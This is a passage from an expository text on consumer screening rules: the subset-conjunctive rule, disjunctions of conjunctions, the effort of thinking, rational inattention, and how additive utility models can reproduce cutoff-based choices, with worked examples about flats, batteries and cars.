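The conjunctive rule did far worse than the others, which is unsurprising given that people accepted 82 per cent of the cards. The rule with t = 2 did best, but beat the logistic regression by only about 5 points. The two models are about equally flexible, since the logistic regression has seven coefficients and seven of the rule's eleven acceptance probabilities are not fixed at 0 or 1.

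With t = 2, the estimated acceptance probabilities were as follows.

| Attribute | Levels and acceptance probabilities |
|---|---|
| Price | current 1.00; 25% higher 0.69; 50% higher 0.00 |
| Built-in meter | yes 0.53; no 0.00 |
| Environmental safety | yes 0.66; no 0.14 |
| Rapid recharge | yes 0.94; no 0.76 |
| Longer life | yes 0.62; no 0.00 |

Jedidi and Kohli work out the case of a battery at the current price with rapid recharge and none of the other improvements. The price is certain to pass, so the battery needs one more attribute to pass. The missing meter and the standard life are certain to fail. Rapid recharge fails with probability 0.06 and the lack of environmental safety with probability 0.86, so both fail with probability 0.06 × 0.86, or about 0.05. The buyer therefore considers the battery with probability of about 0.95.

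Raising the price by 25 per cent lowers this probability to 0.70, and raising it by 50 per cent lowers it to 0.13, because the battery must then pass on both recharge and environmental safety. The logistic regression gives 0.92, 0.71 and 0.34 at the three prices. The models differ noticeably only for the expensive battery with a single improvement. If the expensive battery has all four improvements, both models give a probability of about 0.92.

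Jedidi and Kohli then allowed for segments. The three-segment model gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, and t = 2 again did better than t = 1.

| Acceptance probability, t = 2 | Segment 1 (62% of buyers) | Segment 2 (5%) | Segment 3 (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price: current / +25% / +50% | 0.87 / 0.50 / 0.07 | 1.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.89 / 0.00 |
| Meter: yes / no | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.00 |
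| Environmental safety: yes / no | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| Rapid recharge: yes / no | 0.95 / 0.82 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.91 |
| Longer life: yes / no | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.16 / 0.00 |

Buyers in Segment 1 care most about new features. At a 50 per cent higher price, their probability of considering a battery with no improvements is 6 per cent, and longer life alone raises it to 83 per cent. Segment 2 consists of nine people who accept only the current price, whatever the battery offers. Buyers in Segment 3 also put price first but tolerate a 25 per cent increase.

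In Segment 3, rapid recharge passes nearly every time, whether or not the battery has it. A battery therefore usually needs only one more pass, and Jedidi and Kohli judge that the disjunctive version describes this segment better. The same is true of battery life in Segment 2 and, to a lesser extent, of recharge in Segment 1, so in every segment the two-pass rule works much like a one-pass rule over the other attributes. The log-likelihoods are also close, at −1476 for t = 2 and −1483 for t = 1. The study gives good evidence against a conjunctive rule for these buyers, but only weak evidence that they needed two acceptable attributes instead of one.

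Jedidi and Kohli estimated the models on 26 cards from each buyer and predicted the answers to the remaining six. The logistic regression was right 89 per cent of the time, and the t = 1 and t = 2 models were right 90 per cent of the time. Predicting that buyers accept every card would have been right about 82 per cent of the time. For all three models, the predicted share of buyers accepting each card was off by 4 percentage points on average.

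Jedidi and Kohli conclude that their model is valuable for its insight into how consumers decide, not for better predictions. But that insight is useful only if the model describes those decisions correctly, and equal hit rates cannot establish that. The three-segment logistic regression also fitted somewhat better than either rule, at −1454, and its estimates already reflected the price limits. In Segment 2, a 25 per cent price increase lowered utility by 6.57, while the charge meter, the only feature with a significant effect, added 1.25. Those coefficients would also show a manager that these buyers will not pay more.

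### One attribute, one vote

For any t below m, a person who follows the subset-conjunctive rule counts how many attributes pass and ignores which ones. This allows a limited kind of compensation. When t = 2, for example, Q's short commute and large size make up for its high rent. How far an attribute is from its threshold still makes no difference, so the tenant would accept Q even at a rent of 5000 euros.

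Some attributes can still matter more than others. Jedidi and Kohli measure an attribute's importance by how much its acceptance probability varies across levels, and an attribute with a very strict or very lax test has little influence. But the rule cannot make one attribute essential while letting others substitute for each other. Suppose a tenant requires an acceptable rent and either a short commute or enough space. A flat that fails only on size and a flat that fails only on rent both pass two tests, but this tenant accepts the first and rejects the second. To represent this choice, the rule would have to count rent twice and require a total of three out of four.

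The count also depends on how the researcher describes the alternatives. If the researcher lists floor area and number of rooms separately, a large flat will usually pass on both, and a tenant who requires any two passes will accept it at any rent and any distance. In an experiment, t may therefore reflect the design of the cards as well as the person's standards.

Treating attributes as interchangeable makes most sense when they are all signs of the same thing. Kohli and Jedidi note that cancerous cells are altered in several ways at once, so a doctor who finds any two signs has reason for concern. Rent and commute are not signs of a single hidden quality. A tenant who counts them equally avoids deciding which matters more, but may end up with an unaffordable flat.

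### Disjunctions of conjunctions

Jedidi and Kohli ended their article by suggesting a model in which an alternative has to satisfy only one of several screening rules. A *disjunction of conjunctions* is such a model. The person accepts an alternative if it meets every condition on at least one of several lists. Dzyabura gives the example of a buyer of a handheld GPS device who would consider a black-and-white screen if the device is small and the resolution high, but wants a colour screen on a large device. Counting acceptable features cannot reproduce this, because whether black and white is acceptable depends on the size of the device.

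The tenant with a veto on rent can be described with two lists, one for rent and commute and another for rent and size. Brathwaite, Vij and Walker (2017), in *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics*, describe a softer version, in which rent counts for more than the other attributes but isn't essential. Their example is someone who would like a rent below 1000 dollars and a home near a park, a subway station and work. This person accepts any home with an acceptable rent and at least one of the other three advantages, but also accepts a home with too high a rent if it has all three.

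The earlier rules are special cases of a rule that accepts an option if it meets every condition on at least one list. A single list gives a conjunctive rule, and lists of one condition each give a disjunctive rule. For the subset-conjunctive rule, Brathwaite and colleagues require all the lists to have the same length. Strictly, the lists must also include every combination of that many conditions. Suppose a tenant accepts a flat with a good rent and a good commute, or one with a good size and a balcony. The two lists have equal length, but the tenant's rule is not subset-conjunctive because it rejects a flat with only a good rent and a balcony, which also meets two of the four conditions.

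The lists can use different cutoffs for the same attribute. For example, a tenant might accept a flat of at least 50 square metres for up to 1000 euros, or a flat within ten minutes of work for up to 1200. This tenant accepts P and Q and will pay 200 euros more for a short commute, which looks like a trade-off made in one step. More lists could add more steps, until the rule became hard to distinguish from a weighted sum with a minimum score.

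This flexibility is the main difficulty. Dzyabura calls a list a *pattern* and lets it require either the presence or the absence of a feature. With 16 yes-or-no features, the number of patterns with exactly s conditions is the number of ways to choose s features out of 16, multiplied by 2 to the power s. There are 32 patterns with one condition, 512 with up to two, 4992 with up to three, 34,112 with up to four and almost 20 million with up to ten. Each respondent in the GPS study judged only 32 devices, and a rule with one full description for each accepted device would fit any set of answers perfectly.

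Dzyabura therefore limits patterns to four conditions and penalises rules with many patterns. Among patterns that fit a person's answers equally well, the method favours those that also fit other respondents. The limits reflect evidence that people use simple rules, but they are also a standard way to stop a flexible model from fitting noise, and Dzyabura acknowledges that the data cannot separate the two explanations. With one of the estimation methods, 7.1 per cent of respondents needed two patterns, and the rest needed only one, so their fitted rule was a conjunction over a few particular features. The penalty favours this result, so it does not prove that people lack a second pattern, but it seems that only a minority needed the additional flexibility. The method still predicted better than the other rules in the comparison.

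### Later ways of finding people's rules

Brathwaite and colleagues offer a way to estimate such rules with *decision trees*, a common machine-learning method that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each path through the tree that ends in acceptance is a list of conditions, and these paths together form a disjunction of conjunctions. For the tenant with two rent limits, the tree might first test whether the rent is at most 1000 euros. If so, it tests size and accepts the flat if it is large enough. If the flat is too small, or the rent is between 1000 and 1200 euros, the tree tests whether the commute is at most ten minutes. The tree accepts the same flats as the tenant's original rule, but through three separate paths instead of two overlapping lists.

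Comparing all possible trees would take too long, so the usual algorithm picks the single question that best separates the data, splits the data by the answer, and repeats the search in each part. It may miss the best tree because it never reconsiders an earlier question. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) is more restrictive, with constraints that allow only consideration sets that a conjunctive rule, or alternatively a disjunctive rule, could produce.

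Another response to the shortage of data is to adapt the questions to each person. In *Active Machine Learning for Consideration Heuristics*, Dzyabura and Hauser (2011) use a person's earlier answers to choose the next question, picking the one expected to remove the most uncertainty about that person's rule. If someone has rejected several cars for their price, asking about another expensive one would reveal little, so a question about a different feature is more useful. In a carmaker's web survey, these questions identified people's screening rules better than questions based on the mix of cars on the market.

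All these methods treat a person's rule as given. Bell, Lee and Russell, in *An Empirical Model of Screening Rule Choice*, instead assume that consumers choose a rule by weighing the expected utility of the alternatives it keeps against the effort of thinking about them. Their framework could include disjunctions of conjunctions, but they estimate it only with conjunctive rules over particular attributes, which had fitted better than disjunctive rules in early trials. Their data are the consideration sets reported by 500 American buyers of compact cars in a 2012 survey. They estimate that nearly all of these buyers screened by brand, about three quarters by power and by fuel economy, and about half by price.

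Because the rule can change, one product can affect whether people consider another. In a simulation, Bell and colleagues made the Subaru Impreza 10 per cent more fuel-efficient. More simulated buyers then screened on fuel economy, and more considered the Ford Focus, another economical car. Under a fixed subset-conjunctive rule, changing the Impreza could not affect whether anyone finds the Focus acceptable.

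The estimates warrant some caution because most of the buyers reported considering only the car they bought, and they answered about three months after the purchase. The model also gives every person a separate random cutoff for each attribute of each car, so with extreme enough cutoffs any rule could produce any consideration set. This makes it hard to be confident about which rule a particular buyer used.

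## Limited mental capacity as an argument for these rules

The usual explanation for why people use conjunctive, disjunctive or subset-conjunctive rules is the trade-off that Bell and colleagues assume between making a better choice and the effort of thinking about it. Time and attention are limited, and checking an alternative against cutoffs takes less of both than working out its utility. If a cutoff rule usually leads to an alternative nearly as good as the best one, using it is sensible, particularly when there are many alternatives. How far this supports each of the three rules depends on how much effort the rule saves and how much it reduces the quality of the choice.

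### Simon's satisfactory alternative

Simon argued that to maximise utility, a person must attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and often know their probabilities. He saw no evidence that people do such computations in complex situations, though he conceded that the unconscious mind might be better at them than introspection suggests.

Herbert Simon used chess to show how much a simpler standard can reduce the work of choosing. He roughly estimated that from the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player. A player who looks only for a sequence that leads to a clearly won position, without checking whether another wins faster, could manage by examining fewer than 100.

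Simon also proposed that people who examine alternatives one after another take the first satisfactory one. Someone selling a house often has to choose this way, because each offer must be accepted or refused before the next arrives. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a persistent seller eventually finds an acceptable offer. A person who finds nothing satisfactory can also widen the search instead of lowering the standard.

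### Counting mental operations

Simon gave no general measure of effort. Shugan (1980), in *The Cost of Thinking*, proposed counting the number of times a person compares two alternatives on one attribute. A tenant who looks for the best of 40 flats by comparing each with the best so far on ten attributes would make 390 comparisons. According to Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, this unit suits only some decision rules. It leaves out multiplying a level by its weight, for example.

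Johnson and Payne (1985), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, used a longer list of *elementary operations*, such as reading a value, comparing two values, adding, multiplying and eliminating an alternative. They programmed a computer to follow several rules for choosing between gambles and counted the operations each rule used. Some rules came close to the accuracy of full calculation with far fewer operations, but which rules did so depended on the gambles.

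In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) extended the simulation to ten rules and to problems that can also be read as choices without risk. Each problem had two, five or eight alternatives with two, five or eight attributes. Attribute levels were random numbers between 0 and 1000. The attribute weights were either similar or very unequal, and in half of the conditions the program removed *dominated* alternatives, those that another alternative matches or beats on every attribute. With two cutoffs and four time limits, there were 288 conditions, and the program ran each rule on 200 problems per condition.

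They measured accuracy by the weighted sum. A rule that always picks the alternative with the highest weighted sum scores 1, and a random choice scores 0 on average. If the best flat is worth 80 points and the average flat 50, a rule that picks a flat worth 74 scores 0.8. The table gives results for six of the rules when there was no time limit.

| Rule | Operations | Accuracy, similar weights | Accuracy, unequal weights | Similar weights, no dominated alternatives | Unequal weights, no dominated alternatives |
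|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unweighted sum | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Elimination by aspects | 82–88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Elimination by aspects, then weighted sum | 102–106 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Satisficing | 49–61 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Satisficing here combines the conjunctive rule with Simon's stopping rule. The program takes the first alternative that passes every test, and picks at random if none does. This rule needs the fewest operations and is by far the least accurate. Much of its inaccuracy comes from the stopping and the random picks. The most efficient cutoff for this rule was 300, which 70 per cent of levels pass. With eight attributes, only about 6 per cent of alternatives pass every test, so a set of eight independent alternatives contains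 no acceptable one 62 per cent of the time, and the program then picks at random.

Elimination by aspects, here with the attributes taken in order of importance, is a better guide to how a conjunctive screen performs because it doesn't stop at the first acceptable alternative. When it reduces the set to three or fewer alternatives and a weighted sum determines the choice among them, accuracy is between 0.66 and 0.84 for about two thirds of the full effort. This is the simulation's strongest result for screening with cutoffs. But the lexicographic rule, which has no cutoffs, does better when weights are unequal, with 60 operations.

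Payne and colleagues did not simulate the disjunctive or the subset-conjunctive rule, so their results are not evidence for either. They also measure accuracy by the weighted sum, which assumes that people want the option with the highest one. For a tenant who cannot pay more than 1000 euros, a rule that picks a flat at 1050 with a high weighted sum is not accurate.

The case for simple rules is stronger under time pressure. Payne and colleagues limited each rule to 50 operations, after which it had to choose based on whatever it had worked out. The accuracy of the weighted sum fell to between 0.12 and 0.28, while elimination by aspects still scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The weighted sum fully evaluates the first few alternatives and may never reach the rest, whereas elimination by aspects gathers some information about each alternative early on. Satisficing uses cutoffs but also works through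 one alternative at a time, and it scored between 0.04 and 0.30. So the order in which a rule processed information helped as much as its use of cutoffs.

This treats every operation as equally demanding, which Payne and colleagues call an oversimplification. To test the measure, Bettman and colleagues trained volunteers to follow six rules, including the conjunctive rule with Simon's stopping, and had them choose among job candidates with each rule in a separate session. A count of operations, weighted by kind, predicted well both how long a choice took and how hard people said it was. Counting operations is therefore a reasonable way to compare the effort of rules, but the experiment does not show that people left to themselves choose the rule with the best balance between effort and accuracy.

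### When one more alternative is worth considering

Another version of the argument concerns the number of alternatives rather than the attributes. Hauser and colleagues summarise a 1990 model by Hauser and Birger Wernerfelt, in which the value of a consideration set is the utility a person expects from its best alternative, minus the cost of finding out which one is best. A person should add an alternative to the set only if the expected gain exceeds the extra cost.

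Suppose that viewing a flat reveals its value to the tenant, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1000 euros. The best of n flats is then worth 1000 × n / (n + 1) euros on average, and one more flat adds

1000 / [(n + 1)(n + 2)].

If each viewing costs 20 euros in fares and time, the tenant should stop after six flats, because the sixth adds 24 euros and the seventh would add only 18. Six viewings leave the tenant with an expected 857 − 120 = 737 euros, while viewing all 40 flats would leave 976 − 800 = 176. If a viewing costs 10 euros, the tenant should see nine.

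Small consideration sets are thus consistent with utility maximisation once utility includes the effort of thinking and searching. Hauser and colleagues report that American consumers typically consider five or six of more than 350 car and truck brands, and argue that the best of those is close in utility to the best of all 350. The model determines how many alternatives to consider but not how to select them. In the example, the tenant could draw six flats at random. Screening on something easy to read, such as the advertised rent, would work better, and so would computing a rough weighted sum from the advertisement. Hauser argues that with many products or many features it is rational both to screen first and to do so with heuristic rules, though the second claim depends on how much effort the rules save.

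### How much reading each rule saves

Suppose a person is screening 40 alternatives, each with ten attributes, and wants to keep about 10 per cent of them. Every test has the same probability p of being passed, independently of the others. The person reads one attribute at a time and stops reading about an alternative once it is clear whether to keep it.

Under the conjunctive rule, one failure settles it. The person reads the second attribute only if the first passed, the third only if the first two passed, and so on. The expected number of readings per alternative is

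1 + p + p² + … + p⁹ = (1 − p¹⁰) / (1 − p).

Keeping 10 per cent requires p¹⁰ = 0.1, so p = 0.794, and the formula gives 0.9 / 0.206 = 4.4 readings.

Under the disjunctive rule, one passing attribute is enough to accept an alternative, so the person keeps reading only while every attribute fails. Replacing p by 1 − p in the formula gives the expected number of readings. Keeping 10 per cent of alternatives requires (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.9, so p is only 0.0105 and the expected number of readings is 0.1 / 0.0105 = 9.5.

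Under a five-of-ten rule, a person can accept an alternative after the fifth pass and reject it after the sixth failure. For a rule that requires t passes out of m, let X be the number of passes in the first n readings. The person reads on only if X is at most t − 1 and the number of failures, n − X, is at most m − t. The expected number of readings is the sum of the probabilities of reading on, for n from 0 to m − 1. For the five-of-ten rule to keep 10 per cent of alternatives, the probability of passing each attribute must be p = 0.267. The person then always reads the first five attributes, and reads the sixth to the tenth with probabilities of 0.999, 0.839, 0.580, 0.329 and 0.136, so the expected number of readings is 7.9.

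The table extends the count to all 40 alternatives. "Comparisons" are tests against a cutoff or, for the two sums, comparisons between alternatives' totals. "Arithmetic" covers multiplying and adding or, for the five-of-ten rule, counting passes. The table leaves out reading the weights or cutoffs.

| Rule | Readings per alternative | Readings in all | Comparisons | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
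| Conjunctive | 4.4 | 175 | 175 | 0 | 350 |
| Five of ten | 7.9 | 315 | 315 | 84 | 714 |
| Disjunctive | 9.5 | 382 | 382 | 0 | 764 |
| Unweighted sum | 10 | 400 | 39 | 360 | 799 |
| Weighted sum | 10 | 400 | 39 | 760 | 1199 |

All three cutoff rules avoid weighing and adding, but only the conjunctive rule saves much reading. The disjunctive rule takes about as many operations as adding up unweighted scores, which is a compensatory rule. Using a weighted sum to choose among the four or so alternatives that pass screening takes about 120 more operations, if the person has to read them again. The total is then about 470 operations with conjunctive screening, or 39 per cent of the number needed to weigh every alternative, and about 880 with disjunctive screening.

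The conjunctive rule needs so few readings in this example because the person rejects nine alternatives out of ten. A rejected alternative takes 3.8 readings on average, while an accepted one takes all ten. For someone who accepts 90 per cent, the averages swap, to 4.4 readings per alternative for the disjunctive rule and 9.5 for the conjunctive. Jedidi and Kohli's battery buyers accepted most of their cards. If their tests were equally strict and independent, they would have needed 3.3 readings per card under a disjunctive rule and 5.5 under a conjunctive one. Limited capacity therefore favours the conjunctive rule for cutting down a long list and the disjunctive rule for setting aside a few bad options.

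The value of saving 225 readings depends on how long each reading takes. In the experiments by Payne and colleagues, students without a time limit spent 0.67 seconds on each item they opened on a screen. At that speed, 400 readings take about four and a half minutes and 175 take about two, so the saving would hardly matter to someone choosing a home. If each reading takes a minute, because the person has to look up a bus route or an energy bill, the saving is nearly four hours.

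Simon's stopping rule saves more readings than any of the cutoff rules. If one alternative in ten is acceptable, a person who takes the first acceptable one examines about ten of the 40 on average, which takes 43 readings under the conjunctive rule. A person who computes a full weighted sum for each alternative and takes the first total above a minimum needs 99. Both are far below 400, and the second person still lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Simon's house seller is like the second person, with an aspiration level for a single sum of money. Part of the saving in Simon's account therefore comes from accepting less than the best, which does not require a non-compensatory rule.

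### Scanning by attribute and using filters

A tenant can also read all the rents first, cross out the flats that fail, and then read the commutes of the rest. Under the conjunctive rule, this takes the same 175 readings, because each flat still drops out at its first failure. But it takes less memory, because the tenant has to remember only one cutoff at a time and which flats are crossed out. A tenant who computed weighted sums this way would have to keep 40 running totals, and one who used the five-of-ten rule would have to keep 40 running counts.

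Scanning by attribute also makes it easy to begin with the strictest test. Suppose that one test passes 20 per cent of flats and the other nine together pass half of those, so that the rule still keeps 10 per cent. The tenant then makes an average of 2.3 readings per flat when starting with the strict test, compared with 7.2 when leaving it until last.

Website filters reduce the mental effort of choosing. Hauser and colleagues give the example of an online shop that listed 181 flat-panel televisions in March 2009, and note that filters on price or screen size make simple rules even easier to use. Online shopping also reduces time pressure and search costs, which weakens the need for simple rules. Filters on different attributes normally work together as a conjunctive rule. Someone who wanted any one of ten features could run ten searches and pool the results, but someone who wanted any five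 of ten would need 252 searches. This gives the conjunctive rule a large advantage, which is due more to how shops build their websites than to limited mental capacity. A site that asked shoppers how much weight they give each attribute and sorted the products by total score would make utility maximisation just as easy.

### What it costs to set the cutoffs

The counts above leave out the effort of finding the right cutoffs, and so did the simulations. Payne and colleagues ran a pilot with cutoffs of 100, 300 and 500 and picked the ones that best balanced accuracy and effort. They noted that finding the best cutoff for each decision would itself take effort.

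Simon's example of a house seller shows how much a person would have to know to choose optimally. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything between 100,000 and 200,000 euros, and that the seller must sell by the fourth day. On the last day the seller accepts any offer, which will average 150,000. On the third day, the seller should therefore refuse anything below 150,000. Working backwards gives a cutoff of 162,500 on the second day and about 169,500 on the first. These cutoffs are easy to apply, but calculating them requires knowing the whole distribution of future offers. Simon thought that real sellers avoid the calculation by starting with a high cutoff and adjusting it as offers come in.

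Adjusting the cutoffs also takes effort, particularly with many attributes. In the example of 40 alternatives, a pass rate of 79.4 per cent leaves four on average. If the tenant is a little too strict and the pass rate is 70 per cent, an average of 1.1 are left, with a 32 per cent chance that none is. If the pass rate is 90 per cent, an average of 14 are left. At either 70 or 90 per cent, the tenant has to change some cutoffs and go through at least part of the list again.

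The simulations also supplied the weights for the weighted sum, so the effort of setting cutoffs should not be counted against cutoff rules alone. Someone who has never thought about how many euros a minute of commuting is worth has to work that out, and a limit on rent may be easier to state. People can also carry cutoffs over from one purchase to the next. Hauser and colleagues expect consumers to use simple rules more often when they know a product category well, and less often when products are new and have unfamiliar features or when there are few alternatives. This fits the idea that cutoffs take little effort to use once a person has them.

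The same difficulty arises when a person has to choose a rule. Payne and colleagues conclude that no simple rule did well in every environment, so a person who wants good results with little effort has to switch between rules. Satisficing and the unweighted sum, for instance, lost much of their accuracy when dominated alternatives were removed. Calculating the best rule for each problem would take more work than the rule saves, which is why Simon stressed that people generally don't know their search costs. Learning from experience may be enough, and the students in the experiments by Payne and colleagues did adapt their way of searching. Adaptation has limits, though. In *When time is money*, delay reduced what people could earn, and those told to aim for accuracy earned less than those told to save effort.

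### Rational inattention

Economists have a different way of modelling limited capacity that keeps additive utility. The theory of *rational inattention*, which Christopher Sims introduced in macroeconomics in 2003, assumes that people decide how much information to process by weighing its benefit against the effort of processing it. *Discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention* (Turlo, Fina and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to products with several attributes. People take in *simple* attributes without effort, but have only beliefs about *complex* ones until they spend effort on them. The paper's example is a car with a list price that anyone can read and a discount that depends on complicated conditions.

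The person chooses how precisely to learn about the complex attributes so as to maximise expected utility minus λ times the amount of information processed, where λ is the cost per unit of information. The probability of choosing alternative a then follows a modified logit formula:

Pr(a) = P(a) × exp(u(a) / λ) / Σ P(b) × exp(u(b) / λ),

where u is the actual utility, the sum runs over all alternatives b, and P(a) is the probability of choosing a before processing the complex attributes, given the simple ones. The randomness comes from incomplete attention and not, as in the random utility model, from what the analyst cannot see. For some alternatives, the best P(a) is exactly zero. The person never chooses them, whatever their complex attributes turn out to be, and the rest form the consideration set.

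Some invented numbers for the car show how this produces a cutoff. Let the list price be x euros more than the car is worth to the buyer, and let one car in five qualify for a discount of 500 euros. The alternative is to buy nothing, with a utility of zero. By the condition in Turlo and colleagues' article, the buyer drops the car without checking the discount if the average of exp(u / λ) is at most 1:

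0.8 × exp(−x / λ) + 0.2 × exp((500 − x) / λ) ≤ 1,

which is the same as

x ≥ λ × ln(0.8 + 0.2 × exp(500 / λ)).

If information costs nothing, the limit is 500 euros, because the buyer always checks and no discount covers more than that. The limit falls to 342 euros with λ at 100 and 235 with λ at 200, and it approaches the average discount of 100 euros as λ grows. If a car is priced 300 euros too high, a buyer with λ at 200 never buys it, although one time in five the discount would bring its price 200 euros below its value to the buyer. With λ at 100, the buyer checks only roughly, and buys 41 per cent of the cars that qualify for the discount and 0.5 per cent of those that don't.

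The buyer with λ at 200 appears to reject any car above a certain list price, whatever the discount, yet this buyer's utility treats a euro of discount exactly like a euro off the price. Choices can also look disjunctive. Suppose one car in five has a hidden fault that costs 500 euros to repair. If the list price is at least 235 euros below what the car is worth to the buyer, a buyer with λ at 200 buys without checking for the fault, so the low price alone is enough for a purchase. Turlo and colleagues describe the choices their model predicts as non-compensatory, even though the utility is additive. Consideration sets and ignored attributes are therefore not enough to show that a person has non-compensatory preferences or follows a fixed rule.

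The two explanations make different predictions. Under rational inattention, the cutoff depends on what the buyer believes and on what is at stake. If half of the cars qualified for the discount, and buyers knew it, the limit with λ at 200 would rise from 235 to 377 euros. A buyer with a fixed price limit would not change it. An analyst who sees choices from only one market, where the discounts stay the same, cannot tell the two kinds of buyer apart.

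Rational inattention assumes that buyers solve a harder problem than utility maximisers do, so it is more plausible for habits learned over many choices than for deliberate calculation. Turlo and colleagues also have to assume what people believe and which attributes are complex. Only the ratio of utility to λ can be estimated from choice data, so a buyer who cares little about cars can't be distinguished from one who finds information hard to process. Earlier versions for estimation avoided a numerical solution by assuming beliefs that reduce the model to the ordinary multinomial logit. Every alternative then has a positive probability, so the consideration sets disappear.

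## When an additive utility gives the same answers, and when it cannot

The buyers in Turlo and colleagues' model have an additive utility but choose as if they followed cutoffs. Conversely, a weighted sum can reproduce every accept-or-reject decision of a person who strictly follows a cutoff rule.

### The same decisions from a weighted sum

In an appendix, Jedidi and Kohli prove this for every subset-conjunctive rule. Give each attribute the same positive weight β, add up the weights of the attributes that pass, and subtract a constant:

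u = β × (x1 + x2 + … + xm − α).

Suppose the person accepts an alternative if u is at least zero. Since β is positive, this happens exactly when the number of passes is at least α. The number of passes is a whole number, so if α is above t − 1 and no higher than t, the person accepts exactly those alternatives with at least t passes. For the tenant with three tests, β = 1 and α = 1.5 give P, Q, R and S scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so the tenant accepts P and Q, as the two-of-three rule requires. Raising α to 2.5 gives the conjunctive rule, and lowering it to 0.5 gives the disjunctive rule.

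The weights here apply to yes-or-no judgements, so the part-worth of rent is β up to 1000 euros and zero above that. The utility used earlier has no such step, because each euro of rent lowers it by 0.01. But analysts often estimate a separate part-worth for each level, as in the battery study, and an additive utility of that kind can include such a step.

A second formula gives the same decisions. For the two-of-three rule, Kohli and Jedidi write

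u = −1 + x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3.

Each product is 1 only if both of its attributes pass, so u reaches zero exactly when at least one pair passes. For any t of two or more, the formula adds up the products of every group of t attributes. An analyst would normally take the first formula to mean that each attribute contributes separately, and the second to mean that attributes count only in combination. But both accept the same alternatives, so no set of error-free answers can separate them. Kohli and Jedidi point out that showing people every possible combination of levels would not help, and that an analyst cannot estimate a model that contains both sets of terms.

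Even in the first formula, any α in the right interval works, and so does any positive β. The weights can also be unequal. With weights of 2 for rent, 3 for commute and 4 for size, and a minimum score of 5, any two passes are enough and no single pass is. A tenant with these weights seems to care twice as much about size as about rent, but makes the same decisions as one who weights them equally.

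In a logistic regression, the lack of an upper limit on β causes a practical problem. With α at 1.5 and β at 10, the model gives a flat with one pass a 0.7 per cent probability of acceptance and a flat with two passes 99.3 per cent. A β of 20 moves these probabilities closer to 0 and 100 per cent, which fits error-free answers better, and larger values keep improving the fit. The estimation therefore never converges on a best set of weights, and Jedidi and Kohli conclude that the additive model may be impossible to estimate when people make few errors.

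With a few errors, the estimates become finite. Kohli and Jedidi say that a subset-conjunctive rule would then appear in a logistic regression with one term per attribute as weights all about equal to β, predicted probabilities all close to 0 or 1, and an intercept of about −tβ. The intercept condition is slightly off, because an intercept of exactly −tβ would give an alternative with t passes a probability of one half. An intercept near −(t − ½)β is consistent with the other two conditions.

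These signs disappear when people make more errors. Kohli and Jedidi generated answers with larger errors from a two-of-five rule. A stepwise logistic regression, which adds terms as long as they are statistically significant, selected all five attributes, a few pairs, and one group of three with a negative weight. A regression with only single attributes and one with only pairs fitted about equally well, and neither gave any sign of the two-of-five rule.

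### Why a good fit does not show that people trade off

This explains why the logistic regression did almost as well as the cutoff rules for the battery buyers. An additive model can fit accept-or-reject answers well even if nobody weighed the attributes, because a good fit requires only that some set of weights reproduces the answers.

Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, point out that an additive utility can also produce the same ranking as a lexicographic rule if each weight is half the one before. With weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, a flat that passes only the first test scores 1, and a flat that passes only the other three scores ⅞, so the lesser advantages together cannot make up for missing the main one. Rankings are still a stricter test of additive models. Yee and colleagues note that fewer than one in a thousand of the possible rankings of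 the 32 products in their design can be produced by any set of additive weights.

As with the tumour data, two models can do equally well and still disagree, here about products that nobody has yet been offered. In Jedidi and Kohli's computer experiment, 297 people each saw eight sets of computers and chose at most one from each. The subset-conjunctive model fitted best when a computer had to be acceptable on at least four of its five attributes. Jedidi and Kohli compared it with a Dogit model, an extension of the logit in which some people consider only one alternative or none. On choices held back from estimation, the average error in predicted shares was 0.015 for the subset-conjunctive model and 0.016 for the Dogit model. When they simulated a market of three well-equipped computers, cutting one brand's price from the highest level to the lowest raised its probability of being chosen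 by 0.14 in the subset-conjunctive model and by 0.28 in the Dogit model. That difference would matter to a manager deciding on a discount, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is right. It doesn't isolate the effect of cutoffs either, because the models also treat the option of buying nothing differently.

People may not use attributes in the way either model assumes. Louviere and Meyer (2012), in *Formal Choice Models of Informal Choices*, recall a 1987 experiment in which Meyer asked people to predict the strength of unfamiliar copper alloys from their production methods. After several rounds of feedback, the participants predicted well, as if they had learned the formula behind the strengths. But those who talked aloud while judging compared each alloy with similar ones they remembered and gave no sign of using a formula.

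Louviere and Meyer then work out when such comparisons look additive. If the true values are additive and the person has already tried every product, the comparisons are exactly additive. In their simulated example with two six-level attributes, they are also close to additive for someone who has tried only the best product and the worst. For someone who knows only three middling products, an additive model fits badly, and the analyst finds curves and interactions that come from inexperience and may vanish as the person learns. So the fit of an additive model, good or poor, does not prove whether a person makes trade-offs or uses a cutoff rule.

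### Capping how much one attribute can outweigh another

Because the unrestricted additive model can imitate a lexicographic rule, Yee and colleagues use the word "compensatory" only for additive models in which less important attributes can make up for a more important one. They call a person *q-compensatory* if none of the person's weights is more than q times any other. At q = 1 all weights are equal. As q grows, the restriction loosens until the model becomes the ordinary additive one. The analyst can fit the restricted model and a lexicographic model to the same answers and see which predicts new answers better.

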